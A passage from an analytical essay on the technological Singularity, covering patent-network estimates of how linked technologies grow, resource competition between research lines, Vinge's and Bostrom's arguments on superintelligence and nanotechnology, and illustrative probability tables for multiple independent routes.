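The links then multiply the effect of research effort by about 6.7 when β is 0.85 and by about 17 when it is 0.94. An improvement in one field helps others, which help still others, but the effect shrinks at every step. With β above 1, the effect would grow at every step, and growth rates would explode.

Pichler and colleagues also fitted the model to data up to 2002 and forecast the number of patents in each field from 2003 to 2017. On average, its percentage error was 20 points smaller than that of a standard method applied to each field alone, and it was more accurate for 63 per cent of the fields. The average advantage rose to 28 points when they gave the model the future growth of the neighbouring fields, which a real forecaster would not have.

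This is good evidence that linked technologies grow together, but weaker evidence that one causes another to grow. A boom in research funding could raise patenting in several related fields at once. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) calls it uncertain how a shock to one sector spreads to others. Patent counts also don't measure how much a technology improves, and the model does not cover entirely new fields, which matter most to anyone expecting a Singularity.

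A β below 1 does not rule out an intelligence explosion either, because the model treats research effort as unaffected by the growth of knowledge. In the full version, new knowledge grows with R^α × K^β, where R is research effort and K is existing knowledge. If machines did the research and their numbers rose in proportion to knowledge, growth would explode whenever α + β exceeded 1. With β at 0.94, any α above 0.06 would be enough. Pichler and colleagues did not estimate α separately, so their data can't show whether this would happen.

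### How the lines slow one another

The seven lines also compete for money, people and equipment. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, an amount that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about every eight hours in 2026. Some investors might have backed implants if AI had looked less profitable, though nobody has measured how many. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The work requires skills in machine learning and graphics chips, and AI companies can pay far more for those skills than universities can.

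The shortages of memory and electricity also affect the smaller lines of development. Brain emulation depends particularly on memory, and AI developers are buying most of the fastest kind. This raises the price of the hardware brain researchers would need to simulate neurons, although AI also gives them better software for tracing neurons.

Public opposition to one line of development can also slow others. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by early 2025. Residents often object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills, but a cancelled data centre could have provided computing power to biologists and chip designers too. A serious accident in one line of development might turn people against the others.

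Vinge doubted that opposition could stop progress. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such a large advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Human gene editing is a partial counterexample. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and governments did not race to copy him. But edited children would bring a country no advantage for decades, while AI can bring one within months, so Vinge's argument is stronger for AI.

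Fear of one line of development could also help another. Vinge observed in 2010 that many enthusiasts regard intelligence amplification as a safe and comforting path, because people would become smarter themselves. He did not expect extreme amplification to be especially safe if it came suddenly, since "we humans are naturally bloody-minded".

### Superintelligence and nanotechnology

In the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology the two most important technologies. He did not know which would come first, but believed that either would fairly soon lead to the other.

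He argued that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Conversely, nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain. Researchers could then develop AI with neural networks or simulated evolution, perhaps within a few years, or upload outstanding human brains and run them at high speed. If the software proved very hard to write and uploading was impossible, the Singularity would be delayed.

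Bostrom expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress but no Singularity, because people would still have to design complicated machines and medical instruments. He thought superintelligence without nanotechnology might still produce a Singularity, though it would not turn Earth into a giant computer within days.

The argument that nanotechnology would lead to superintelligence is the hardware argument with atom-by-atom manufacturing in place of Moore's law. Supercomputers passed Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, but human-level AI did not follow within a few years. Nanotechnology might provide so much more computing power that the search for software became easier, as Bostrom supposed, but researchers would still need to know what to search for. The path from superintelligence to nanotechnology is more plausible, because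 a greater mind could at least work on the chemistry. It would still need experiments, and it might find that the general assembler is harder to build than its supporters think.

### Whether many routes make a Singularity likelier

Vinge argued in 2010 that one of the strongest reasons to expect a Singularity is the broad range of projects that might lead to it. He counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers, many of whom did not know they were part of the enterprise. His list differed slightly from Broderick's and included AI, amplified intelligence, networks of people and computers, and "Digital Gaia", a world filled with tiny networked sensors and processors.

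The argument depends on how independent the paths are. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Broderick's seven paths has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity. If they are independent, the chance that all seven fail is 0.9^7, or 48 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 52 per cent. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance of a Singularity is only 10 per cent.

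The paths cannot be completely independent on Vinge's account, since three of his four routes of 1993 depended largely on better hardware. To see how much this matters, let h be the chance that hardware improves enough. If it doesn't, every path that depends on it fails; otherwise, each of those paths succeeds independently with a probability of 10 per cent divided by h, which keeps its overall chance at 10 per cent. The last column of the table assumes that nanotechnology and biotechnology do not depend on hardware.

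| Chance that hardware improves enough (h) | At least one success if all seven depend on hardware | At least one success if five depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 52% |
| 80% | 49% | 51% |
| 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 20% | 20% | 35% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% |

A shared need for hardware hardly weakens Vinge's argument if the hardware is likely to arrive, but weakens it a great deal if it isn't. Other shared causes of failure, such as a world war or a long depression, would further lower the overall chance of a Singularity. The patent data also suggest that it is unrealistic to treat the lines of development as independent, because linked technologies tend to grow and slow together.

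The paths also overlap. Self-improving software is a way to reach greater-than-human AI, networked groups increasingly include AI, and nanotechnology would provide tools but not a mind. If only AI, brain technology and biotechnology are separate routes, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent. Allowing for both the overlap and the shared hardware, the overall chance is probably between 25 and 45 per cent. Because the 10 per cent figure is invented, this range illustrates how much having several routes helps and does not forecast a Singularity.

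The paths can offset part of the loss by helping one another. If all seven depend on hardware and h is 50 per cent, the total would rise from 40 to 46 per cent if AI raised every path's chance from 10 to 15 per cent. But the paths are no longer close to equal. If AI had a 50 per cent chance and each of the other six had 2 per cent, the total for independent paths would be 56 per cent, only about 6 points more than for AI alone.
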